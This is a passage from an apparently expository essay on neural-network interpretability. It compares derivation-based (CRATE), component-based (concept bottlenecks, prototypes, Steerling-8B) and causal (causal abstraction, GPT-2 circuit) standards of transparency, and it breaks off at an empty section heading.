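The two groups also disagree about training. Yu and colleagues found that trained networks compress and sparsify better than untrained ones. Hu and colleagues followed CRATE and three variants through training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and measured λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ(Z) − R(Z), which the network is supposed to make small. In untrained networks, this quantity fell through the first nine layers and then rose. During training, its value increased at almost every layer, except in the last few layers of the variant with the derived output matrix. Hu and colleagues suggest that an untrained network compresses too much and discards useful information, which training then restores.

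Both findings could be true. Yu and colleagues measured two parts of the objective separately but did not report the third, R(Z). If training lowered Rᶜ by 5 and R by 10, compression would look better, but the combined quantity would be 5 worse. The datasets and network sizes also differed. Neither group reported the other's measurements on its own networks, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Gregor and LeCun trained their network to solve the same problem that its layers were derived from. CRATE's layers are derived from sparse rate reduction, but the network is trained to predict correct labels, so there is little reason to expect training to optimize sparse rate reduction. If worse compression lowers the classification error, gradient descent will make compression worse.

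Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, make a similar point about unrolled transformers in general. The proofs that their layers reduce an objective hold only when the weights meet certain conditions, and ordinary training does not guarantee that they will. They report that trained unrolled transformers do not steadily reduce the objective from layer to layer.

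Their remedy is to constrain training so that each layer must reduce the expected loss by a set fraction compared with the layer before. They tried this on a 24-layer version of RoBERTa, a conventional language model, trained to classify film reviews. With ordinary training, the loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at the nineteenth. With the constraints, it fell smoothly, and the model coped better with noisy inputs. But this loss was the error on the task, not a coding rate, and nobody had derived RoBERTa's layers from an objective. Suitable training can apparently produce step-by-step descent without a derived architecture, and it is still needed when the architecture is derived.

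### Later versions

In a later paper from Ma's group and collaborators, *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) remove the ISTA step and use Z + η · A(Z) alone, again without the shrinking factor. They model each token as a signal inside one subspace plus noise in the others, and test whether the layer improves the ratio of signal to noise rather than whether it lowers a coding rate. They prove that, with high probability, each layer multiplies the ratio by 1 + ητ, where τ is a threshold applied to the attention weights.

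Tokens can grow without lowering the signal-to-noise ratio. If the signal has size 1 and the noise 0.5, the ratio is 2. Enlarging the signal by a tenth without changing the noise raises the ratio to 2.2, although the token is now longer and takes more information to store.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The subspaces must be known, the same at every layer and at right angles to each other, the noise must be small, and the softmax must have the threshold τ. Since τ is greater than ½ and the weights add up to 1, at most one token can pass the threshold. Under the theorem's assumptions that is the token being updated, so the proof covers a case in which each token attends only to itself. Wang and colleagues confirmed the steady improvement with ordinary softmax on artificial data that fit their model, but in real networks they learn separate subspaces for each layer. They call the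 model of the tokens idealised.

This justifies the attention step for a different purpose, but it does not correct the original derivation. Buchanan and colleagues' textbook does not correct it either. It derives the step with the shrinking factor, then presents a layer without that factor and does not explain the change there. It also repeats the claim that the layers lower both Rᶜ and the measure of sparsity.

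A separate group, Bai, Wang and colleagues, has come closer to an answer in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, prepared for a 2027 conference. They move the term R(Z) out of the architecture and into the training loss. They handle the other two terms with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), an algorithm that splits a problem into parts, solves them in turn and keeps the partial solutions consistent. The resulting layer, AoT-ADMM, reduces the old token before adding attention, as the derivation requires. Training adjusts the layer's three coefficients from their derived values, but they must stay non-negative and add up to 1, so the layer cannot go back to adding attention to an unreduced token.

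With about a third fewer parameters, AoT-ADMM reached 88.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 89.18% for CRATE trained in the same way. It also beat Wang and colleagues' attention-only design by 4.68 percentage points at equal size. This deals with the missing factor, but Bai and colleagues still use the approximate gradient. They report accuracy, size and training loss but not the coding rate before and after each attention step, so it is still unknown whether their trained layers compress.

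### What a sound derivation would explain

The derivation standard resembles a theory of explanation in the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from true statements of general laws and particular facts. For example, the laws of motion and the present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon explain an eclipse. Ma's group likewise takes an objective and the rules of optimisation as premises and deduces the form of a layer.

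CRATE has trouble meeting even this standard. Its premises lead to a layer with a shrinking factor and the derived output matrix, which is not the layer in use. AoT-ADMM shows that researchers can close part of this gap, so the case against the view should not depend on one faulty step.

A well-known objection to Hempel's theory, usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, applies even to faultless deductions. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long. One can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's angle, and this explains the shadow's length. One can equally well deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height, which depends on the person who put it up.

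CRATE's derivation explains why its designers chose layers of a certain form, but not why the weights have the values they do, since training set those to reduce classification error. It explains less about ordinary transformers. Their designers chose attention years before Ma's group derived a similar formula, so sparse rate reduction was not their reason for choosing it. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues also cite derivations of attention-like layers from several other objectives, so a layer's form is not enough to determine which objective, if any, a trained network optimizes.

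Nor does an objective determine the mechanism that achieves it. The objective for the exclusive-or network is to have no error on the four possible inputs. The network described earlier, h1 − 2·h2, achieves this, and so does

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

The second network returns 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). One of its hidden units is active only for (1, 0), the other is active only for (0, 1), and the output adds them. In the first network, one unit counts the ones among the inputs, and the other corrects the total when there are two. The two networks can give different outputs for other inputs. For (2, 1), the first returns −1 and the second returns 1. For (0.5, 0.5), the first returns 1 and the second returns 0.

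A defender of the derivation standard can reply that unrolled optimisation specifies the form of every layer as well as the final goal. But the two exclusive-or networks also have the same form, with two ReLU units and a linear output, and differ only in their weights. In CRATE, too, training supplies the weights. A CRATE network therefore has the same derivation before and after training, whether it learns to recognise dogs or tumours. Buchanan and colleagues count this as an advantage because it suggests that the design will suit many tasks. It also means that a doctor can't learn anything from the derivation about which features of a scan led the network to report a tumour.

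The derivation does make a network easier to investigate, because it states an objective that others can test. Hu and colleagues could find a fault in CRATE's attention step only because Yu and colleagues had stated the step's purpose in a formula. Hu and colleagues point out that the same measure is not properly defined for a standard transformer, which has no single set of subspaces to measure against.

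It may also make individual units easier to interpret. Hao Bai and Yi Ma, in *Improving Neuron-Level Interpretability with White-Box Language Models* (2025), compared language models built on CRATE with ordinary transformers like GPT-2. In their automated tests, a language model describes what a unit responds to, and the unit's score depends on how well the description predicts its activations on other text. CRATE's units scored up to 103% higher, and the advantage held across layers and model sizes. Bai and Ma attribute this to CRATE's units responding more consistently and more exclusively to relevant words.

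This is evidence that a design meant to produce sparse activations can have a practical benefit. But Bai and Ma had to discover the benefit by experiment, because the objective favors having few activations regardless of what they mean. A unit that responds only to city names and one that responds equally rarely to an arbitrary mixture of words can satisfy it equally well.

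## The view that readable parts are enough

Under the component standard, a model is transparent if each of its parts has a meaning people can understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for models that can meet this standard in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that courts, hospitals and banks should use models built to be interpretable instead of attaching explanations to models that are not.

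Rudin criticizes post-hoc explanations, especially simpler models fitted to imitate a black box. An imitation that agreed with the black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary. One that agrees on 90% of inputs misrepresents the black box on the other 10%, and the person relying on it may not know which cases those are. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

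Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models make worse predictions, calling it a myth at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of past offences. Some US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary program, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin points to a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences that is about as accurate. Rudin also reasons that when many different models fit the same data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be interpretable.

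### Explanation by mechanism

The component standard fits a theory of explanation that the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver set out in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). They hold that to explain something is to describe the parts of the mechanism that produces it, what those parts do and how they are organised. For example, to explain how one nerve cell signals to another, we describe how the first releases molecules that drift across a gap and bind to receptors on the second. On this account, the shadow of Bromberger's flagpole does not explain the pole's height, because the shadow is not part of the mechanism that produced that height.

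Machamer, Darden and Craver say that every such description "bottoms out" in parts that a field accepts without further explanation. If a stage is missing, they call the description a mechanism sketch and the missing stage a black box.

The exclusive-or network has a short description of this kind, in which h1 counts the inputs that are 1 and h2 is active when both are 1. These labels are correct for the four binary input pairs people had in mind, but h2 computes the amount by which the sum of the inputs exceeds 1. For the inputs 3 and 0, it has the value 2 although only one input is active.

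### Additive models

In an additive model, each input passes through its own curve and the model adds up the results:

output = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn).

In the 1980s, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalized additive models, which add together a separate curve for each input. In *Neural Additive Models* (2021), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues make each curve a small neural network with a single input. A graph of that network's output against its input describes it completely, so the curves serve as the explanation and nobody needs to read the weights.

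In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a model of this type, with some added terms for pairs of inputs, to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It ranked patients by their risk of dying slightly better than a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, but using the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Since the effect of asthma was a separate term, doctors could find and remove it.

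A readable curve can still mislead someone who takes it as a fact about the input. If two inputs were always equal in the training data, curves with slopes of 1 and 1 would give the same predictions on that data as curves with slopes of 3 and −1. Lipton's flu model has the same problem.

The form also limits what a model can compute. In any additive model with two inputs, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0), because both totals contain each value of each curve once. For exclusive-or the totals are 0 and 2, so no additive model can compute it. Adding a term for the pair solves the problem, as in x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, and people can read such a term as a coloured map. But 46 inputs make 1,035 possible pairs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and people would learn nothing from a curve for the redness of one pixel.

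### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models handle photographs by first turning them into meaningful inputs. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced them under that name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network, the concept encoder, predicts labelled concepts from the image, such as whether a bird has a black wing. A second model, often a linear one, predicts the species from the concepts alone. Training therefore needs images that people have labelled with the concepts and the species.

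*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two stages. Independent training fits the second stage to the true concept labels. Sequential training fits the encoder first, then the second stage to the encoder's predictions. Joint training fits both at once and balances errors in the concepts against errors in the final answer.

Koh and colleagues' jointly trained model misidentified about 20% of birds in photographs covering 200 species and 112 labelled attributes, compared with about 17.5% for a standard network. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading arthritis from knee X-rays. If a radiologist replaced the model's values for two concepts with the true ones, its typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade.

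The encoder is an ordinary image network, so the design makes only the second stage readable. That may be all a radiologist needs, provided the variable labelled "bone spur" represents only bone spurs.

### Leakage

A concept variable often contains information that its label does not mention, which researchers call leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes information about other concepts from information about the final answer. With C for the true concept label, Ĉ for the model's version of it, Y for the answer and I for the information one variable carries about another, the second kind is present when

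I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

It arises because encoders usually output probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose the data are numbers x spread evenly between −2 and 2, the concept is "x is positive", and the task is to say whether x is more than 1 away from zero. The concept is useless for the task, since half of the positive numbers and half of the negative ones are that far away. But if the encoder outputs the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), that probability is 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.27 at x = −1, so the second stage can get every answer right by checking whether it falls outside the range from 0.27 to 0.73. Whether x is positive explains none of these answers, even though the encoder has made no mistake about the concept.

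Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this leakage happens in trained models even when the concepts are irrelevant to the task. Others had blamed joint training, which trains the encoder to pass on any information that helps with the task. Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage under sequential training, where the encoder is fully trained before the task is introduced. Adding unlabelled variables to take up the extra information did not prevent leakage, and neither did removing correlations between the concept variables.

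High accuracy on the concepts therefore does not prevent leakage, and leakage is easy to miss because it does not lower accuracy on the task. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes measuring it by training one simple classifier to predict the answer from the true concept labels and another to predict it from the model's concept values. If the second classifier does better, the values contain information that the labels do not.

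The most direct repair is to round each probability to 0 or 1 before the second stage uses it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a severe test of this and other designs. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels were unrelated to the pictures, and retrained each model. A model that uses only what the labels mean should then perform at chance. The rounded model was at or near chance, and so was the paper's own design, which also models how concepts depend on one another. A design that treats the concepts as random variables reached 5% on a task with 100 classes, where chance is 1%. A "label-free" design, which passes continuous concept scores to its last stage, remained almost as accurate as it had been with the true labels, so its concept names had contributed almost nothing to its accuracy.

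Rounding lowers accuracy if the listed concepts are not enough to determine the answer. A model that uses only those concepts must then make mistakes that leakage had prevented. Concept embedding models recover the accuracy by giving each concept a list of numbers instead of one. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that this may make them less interpretable than the original design, because longer representations tend to leak more.

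### Prototypes

Prototype networks replace named concepts with examples. Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* (2019). The network classifies a photograph of a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs, much as a birdwatcher might point out that a wing looks like the wing of a particular species.

An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid, with a list of numbers for each region. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each species, which are lists of the same kind. It measures the distance d between a prototype and each region, and converts it into a similarity score,

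log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001 the score is 9.2 for a perfect match and 0.7 at a distance of 1. The network keeps each prototype's best score, and a final linear layer adds the scores up with learned weights. During training, each prototype moves to the nearest region of a real training photograph of its species, so that people can look at it. Depending on the underlying network, ProtoPNet was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the version without prototypes, and sometimes slightly more accurate.

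A person judges similarity by looking at two pictures, while the network computes it from two lists of numbers. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested whether the two comparisons agree. By adding noise too faint to notice, they made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's stomach. That noise was an artificial attack, but ordinary JPEG compression caused a similar failure. Compression hardly changes how a photograph looks, yet it substantially changed the similarity scores in a network trained on a mix of compressed and uncompressed pictures. In both experiments, the arithmetic after the similarity scores remained fully readable, but "this looks like that" was a false description of what the scores measured.

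Later work tries to close this gap. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2021) added information to each prototype about whether colour, shape or texture matters most to its score. PIP-Net (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) trains the network to give the same prototype to two altered copies of the same image patch, so that changes people ignore should matter less to the network. Kim, Meister and colleagues found in *HIVE* (2022) that such explanations can also increase people's trust in a model's predictions, including wrong ones, without helping them tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

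### Steerling-8B

All these models are small. The largest attempt to build a network from labelled parts is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

- Nativeness: the variables named in an explanation take part in computing the output.
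- Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone edits an input or a concept.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for edits of that kind.
- Interpretation: the description that people read is accurate for each variable.
- Coverage: the named variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

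The component standard mainly requires interpretation, while agreement belongs to the causal standard. Madsen and colleagues treat leakage as a failure of interpretation that can occur even when nativeness, agreement and validity all hold. For example, if a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender, an explanation may correctly predict the effect of changing the variable but still mislead someone who reads the label.

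The concepts come from an automated system called Atlas. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages, and an algorithm grouped the tags by meaning. The language model then named the groups, and removing duplicates left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model labeled the whole training text with these concepts. Steerling-8B learned to predict the labels while it learned to fill in missing tokens (words or pieces of words).

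The model has 32 transformer layers, which end in a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary language model computes the score of each possible token directly from h. Steerling-8B first computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each known concept and for each of 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels during training. Each concept also has its own list of 4,096 numbers. The known part k is the sum of the known concepts' lists, weighted by their activations, and the unknown part u is the same for the unknown concepts. The residual e is whatever is left over, h − k − u. If w is the list of weights for a token, that token's score is

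k·w + u·w + e·w.

Each product with k or u can be split further into contributions from individual concepts. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at once, so a person can read the whole list.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether interpretability makes a language model less capable. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on another set, ahead of LLaMA2 7B at 27.9% but far behind LLaDA 8B, which generates text in a similar way, at 54.7%. These models differ in data and training as well as in design. The company made a cleaner comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module. The loss in capability from the module did not appear to grow with scale, but the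 largest of those models used about 250 times less computation than Steerling-8B.

### What the exact split covers

Madsen and colleagues stress that the split of each score involves no approximation. The split is exact because the residual is defined as whatever remains of h after subtracting k and u, so any concepts, even meaningless ones, would give an exact split. Suppose that h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 2), so the score is 5. If k = (2, 0) and u = (0.5, 0.5), the residual is (0.5, 0.5), and the three contributions are 2, 1.5 and 1.5. If k were (−1, 4) instead, the residual would be (3.5, −3.5) and the contributions would be 7, 1.5 and −3.5, which also add up to 5.

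For the same reason, k + u + e always equals h, as Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix. In normal use, the finished model therefore produces the same scores as it would if someone removed the concept module and used h directly. Editing a concept changes a score only if the residual stays at its old value. This weakens the claim to nativeness, because the concept activations are part of the sum but cannot affect its total unless someone intervenes.

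*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design with no residual, in which the model's scores depend on k + u alone. Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in a model of about 1.5 billion parameters and found that leaving out the residual reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from about 36% to 31%. They kept the residual but randomly deleted parts of it during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

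How much the concepts matter therefore has to be measured. The company's metric adds up the absolute values of the contributions and reports the share that comes from known and unknown concepts together. The company also had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well each known concept's label fits the tokens that the concept promotes.

| Stage of training | Share from concepts (%) | Share from residual (%) | Fit of labels (1–5) |
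|---|---|---|---|
| After main training | 85.1 | 14.9 | 3.73 |
| After further training on selected data | 87.6 | 12.4 | 3.77 |
| After training to follow instructions | 89.3 | 10.7 | 3.81 |

The first figure pools the two kinds of concept, so it does not show how much of a prediction the labelled ones explain. Three quarters of the concepts had no labels in training, so people can name them only afterwards, as with any post-hoc explanation. Ignoring signs can also overstate the concepts' contribution. If the labelled concepts contribute 5, the unlabelled ones −4.9 and the residual 1, the concepts' share is 91%, but the score is 1.1 and nearly all of it comes from the residual.

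Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model's release, provides better evidence. Deleting the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on its scores on several benchmarks, so the known and unknown concepts together seem to contain most of what the model needs for those tasks.

Even a perfect split would describe only the last step. It might show that a concept for French geography added 3 to the score of "Paris", but the activation of that concept depends on h, which is computed by 32 layers of attention and multilayer perceptrons. The concept module contains about 4% of the parameters. Similarly, knowing that the exclusive-or network returns h1 − 2·h2 would not explain how it computes h1 and h2. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency". In Machamer, Darden and Craver's terms, they offer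 a mechanism sketch in which most of the network remains a black box.

They do rank the input tokens by influence, using a method that adds up gradients as each token changes from a blank to its actual value. Steerling-8B's training inputs often contained blanks, so the method starts from a kind of input the model was trained on. The ranking shows which words mattered to an output, but not what the layers did with them.

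One of the company's own experiments suggests that the missing part matters. If the concept directions had the same meaning throughout the network, adding one to the hidden states of earlier layers should activate the concept at the end. Late in the main training run, about a third of concepts never activated, however large the addition, and these were among the less frequent concepts. Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to respond to these additions, and its score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. Before this extra training, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16.

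### Whether the labels fit

To test its labels, Guide Labs showed nine annotators lists of words typical of the passages that Atlas had assigned to a concept, but not the concept's name. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less.

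This is good evidence that Atlas names groups of passages sensibly. But the passages came from the training text, and Atlas had labelled them before Steerling-8B existed, so the study does not test whether a variable inside the model matches its label. The ratings in the last column of the table come closer to testing this, though the same language model named the concepts and gave the ratings. An average of 3.8 is slightly below the grade for tokens that "mostly represent the concept with minor noise".

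A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic objection. Guide Labs trains the model's activations to match the labels, and the post compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. Such training could make a model look interpretable even though the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

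The company counters that the concepts lie on the path to the output. It argues in its announcement that if predictions really pass through the concepts, editing them changes what the model does, and it cites the small effect of deleting the residual. This answers the objection for the last step, with known and unknown concepts taken together. It does not answer the objection that a variable can affect the output while its label is wrong or incomplete. In one of Madsen and colleagues' experiments, a small change to the training schedule left benchmark results intact, but the fit of the labels stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7, even though the split was exact in both models.

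Leakage is a particular worry because the known concepts' activations are probabilities, like those in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments. Steerling-8B also relies on unlabelled extra concepts and a penalty on correlations, which resemble two of the remedies that failed in those experiments. As a further safeguard, the true labels replaced the model's own concept predictions for much of the training. None of the company's four interpretability metrics measures leakage, so we don't know whether this safeguard was enough.

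All these measurements come from Guide Labs, which offers the model to customers through a product called Clarity. The weights are public, and Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes an outside developer running the model on a desktop machine. Outsiders could therefore check for leakage by comparing what a simple classifier learns from the true concept labels with what it learns from the model's activations. No independent group appears to have published such a test.

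## The view that an explanation must pass causal tests

A label on part of a network is a claim about what that part does, and researchers can test the claim by changing the part and observing the effects. By the causal standard, a network is transparent to the extent that someone has an account of its mechanism that correctly predicts the effects of changing its internals. The network doesn't have to be designed for transparency. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks carry out, usually start with an ordinary network and then look for such an account.

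### Explanation and intervention

The causal standard fits the theory of explanation in the philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). For Woodward, an explanation lets people say what would have happened if things had been different. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is an outside change that can affect Y only through X. A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm, so the reading does not explain the storm.

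The theory also deals with Bromberger's flagpole, because interventions work in only one direction. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole's height.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, connect this idea with Machamer, Darden and Craver's account of mechanisms. They argue that a key virtue of describing a mechanism's parts and activities is that it shows how someone might change or control the result. The causal standard makes this virtue a requirement, so a readable description of the parts is not enough if it wrongly predicts what happens when the parts change.

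Networks are unusually good subjects for such tests. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can measure and change a network's internal values with perfect accuracy, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. But knowing every number doesn't show people the principles behind a network's behaviour. They therefore try to define when a simpler algorithm that people can follow faithfully describes the network.

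### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues' answer is to compare the network with a high-level algorithm that has a small number of variables. A map gives each variable its own group of units in the network and translates the activations of those units into values of the variable, though it can leave some units out. Researchers change some activations in the network, make the matching change in the algorithm, and check whether the results still correspond. If they correspond for every change that has a match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

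Setting activations to arbitrary numbers would often put the network into states that never occur in use. Geiger and colleagues therefore rely on interchange interventions, which use two inputs, a base and a source. Researchers run the network on the source and record the activations of one group of units. They then run it on the base, but set that group to the recorded values. They do the same with the corresponding variable in the algorithm and compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

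One example from Geiger and colleagues is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, which record whether the first pair matches and whether the second does. They wrote a network by hand in which four hidden units represent each variable. Suppose the base input is two squares followed by a triangle and a pentagon, so the output is "false", and the source input has a mismatched first pair. Replacing the first four units' activations with those from the source gives the network the internal values for two mismatched pairs. According to the algorithm, the output should change to "true", although the base input still contains two squares.

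The share of interchange interventions on which network and algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = E[ 1{ τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i)) } ]

Here i is an interchange intervention drawn from a chosen set, and L(i) is the network's output under it. The function τ translates this output into the algorithm's terms, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and H(ω(i)) is the algorithm's output. The expression in braces is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and E takes the average. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a score of 100% means the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, and a lower score measures how close it comes to doing so.

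When the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, and the score only measures whether the algorithm gives the same answers as the network. Evidence about the mechanism comes from swaps between different inputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the method to trained networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For this reason, it counted only the swaps that changed the output.

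In a trained network, a variable may not have any units to itself. For example, one unit might hold the sum of two quantities and another their difference. Researchers can calculate the two quantities from these units, replace one with its value from another input, and convert the result back into activations. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), a method that searches for suitable conversions has made interchange interventions practical in large language models.

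### Two accounts of the exclusive-or network

The exclusive-or network, y = h1 − 2·h2, is small enough to run the whole test by hand. Consider two hypotheses about it:

- Hypothesis A: h1 means "at least one input is on", h2 means "both inputs are on", and the output is "the first and not the second".
- Hypothesis B: h1 is the number of inputs that are on, h2 is the carry, as in binary addition, and the output is the count minus twice the carry.

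Both give the right output for all four inputs. To tell them apart, we can swap h1 across all 16 pairs of base and source. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, h1 becomes 2 and h2 stays at 0, so the network returns 2. Under Hypothesis A, at least one input is on but not both, so the output should be 1. The table gives the network's output for every pair, with Hypothesis A's prediction in brackets.

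| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) or (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 2 (1) |
| (1, 1) | −2 (0) | −1 (0) | 0 (0) |

Hypothesis A agrees with the network in 10 of the 16 pairs, an accuracy of 62.5%. Swapping h2 instead also gives 10 out of 16. In the other six pairs, the network returns a number that has no counterpart in Hypothesis A, and Geiger and colleagues count such cases as disagreements by default. Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 would be more lenient. Even 62.5% overstates the match, because six of the swaps of h1 replace it with the value it already had. Of the ten that change it, Hypothesis A predicts only four correctly.

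Hypothesis B agrees with the network in all 16 pairs if every number the network can return represents itself. For example, with (1, 1) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, the count and carry are both 1, so the hypothesis correctly predicts −1.

Hypothesis B's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the hypothesis is the network's own formula with names for h1 and h2 and could hardly fail on these inputs. It simplifies very little, whereas the algorithm for the shapes replaces four units with one yes-or-no variable. Hypothesis A is closer to how most people would explain exclusive-or, but it leaves out that h1 is twice as large when both inputs are on, which the network depends on.

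A related test, causal scrubbing, reveals the same fault. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes how researchers replace activations with those from inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, then check whether the behaviour stays the same. Under Hypothesis A, (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equivalent for h1 because each has at least one input on. But using h1's value from (1, 1) while the network processes (0, 1) raises the output from 1 to 2.

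### A circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to explain a trained language model's behaviour in this way. It examines how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences about two people. One of these begins with Mary and John going to the store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object.

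Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads, and each head computes its own weighted sum of the tokens. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Wang and colleagues identified 26 that are together responsible for most of the model's performance on this task. They call these heads and the connections between them a circuit, and they claim that it works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

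Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced the signal along one path with the signal from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell sharply, the path mattered. To test what particular heads contribute, they then altered the information about where the repeated name had first appeared, and the preference fell almost as much as when they disrupted the steering heads directly. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The heads that detect repetition therefore seem to pass on the name's position rather than the name itself.

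To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, meaning they removed those heads to see what happened. Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt later layers that rely on its usual level, so they replaced it with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. On average, the full model scored the correct name 3.56 points higher than the other name. With only the circuit working normally, the gap was 0.46 points smaller, so the circuit retained 87% of it.

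This result shows that the 26 heads are nearly enough for the task, but not that they carry out the three steps. Hypotheses A and B involve the same two units of the exclusive-or network, so no test of which units matter could distinguish between them. The evidence for the three steps comes from the experiments on particular heads.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues also removed all three name movers at once and were surprised to find that the preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads, which did not normally copy the name, had started copying it. They included eight of these backup heads in the circuit. They suspect that the backups developed because dropout, a common training technique, randomly disabled parts of the model.

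Backup mechanisms make ablation harder to interpret, because a small effect does not show that the removed part was doing nothing. They can also make an incomplete explanation look complete. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism and needs only one, a circuit with one copy performs as well as the whole network but leaves out half of what the network uses.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to damage the circuit and the full model in the same way. Let F(C) be the average gap between the two names' scores with only the circuit C working, and F(M) the gap for the full model M. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

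|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example with two copies, removing the known copy stops the circuit from working but not the network, so the difference is large.

The GPT-2 circuit passed this test when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed one type of head at a time. They could not try every set, but when they searched for the most damaging ones, the difference reached 3.09, close to the full model's original 3.56. Most of these sets mixed several types of head and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit therefore predicts the effects of some removals well and others very badly.

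### New sentences and new measurements

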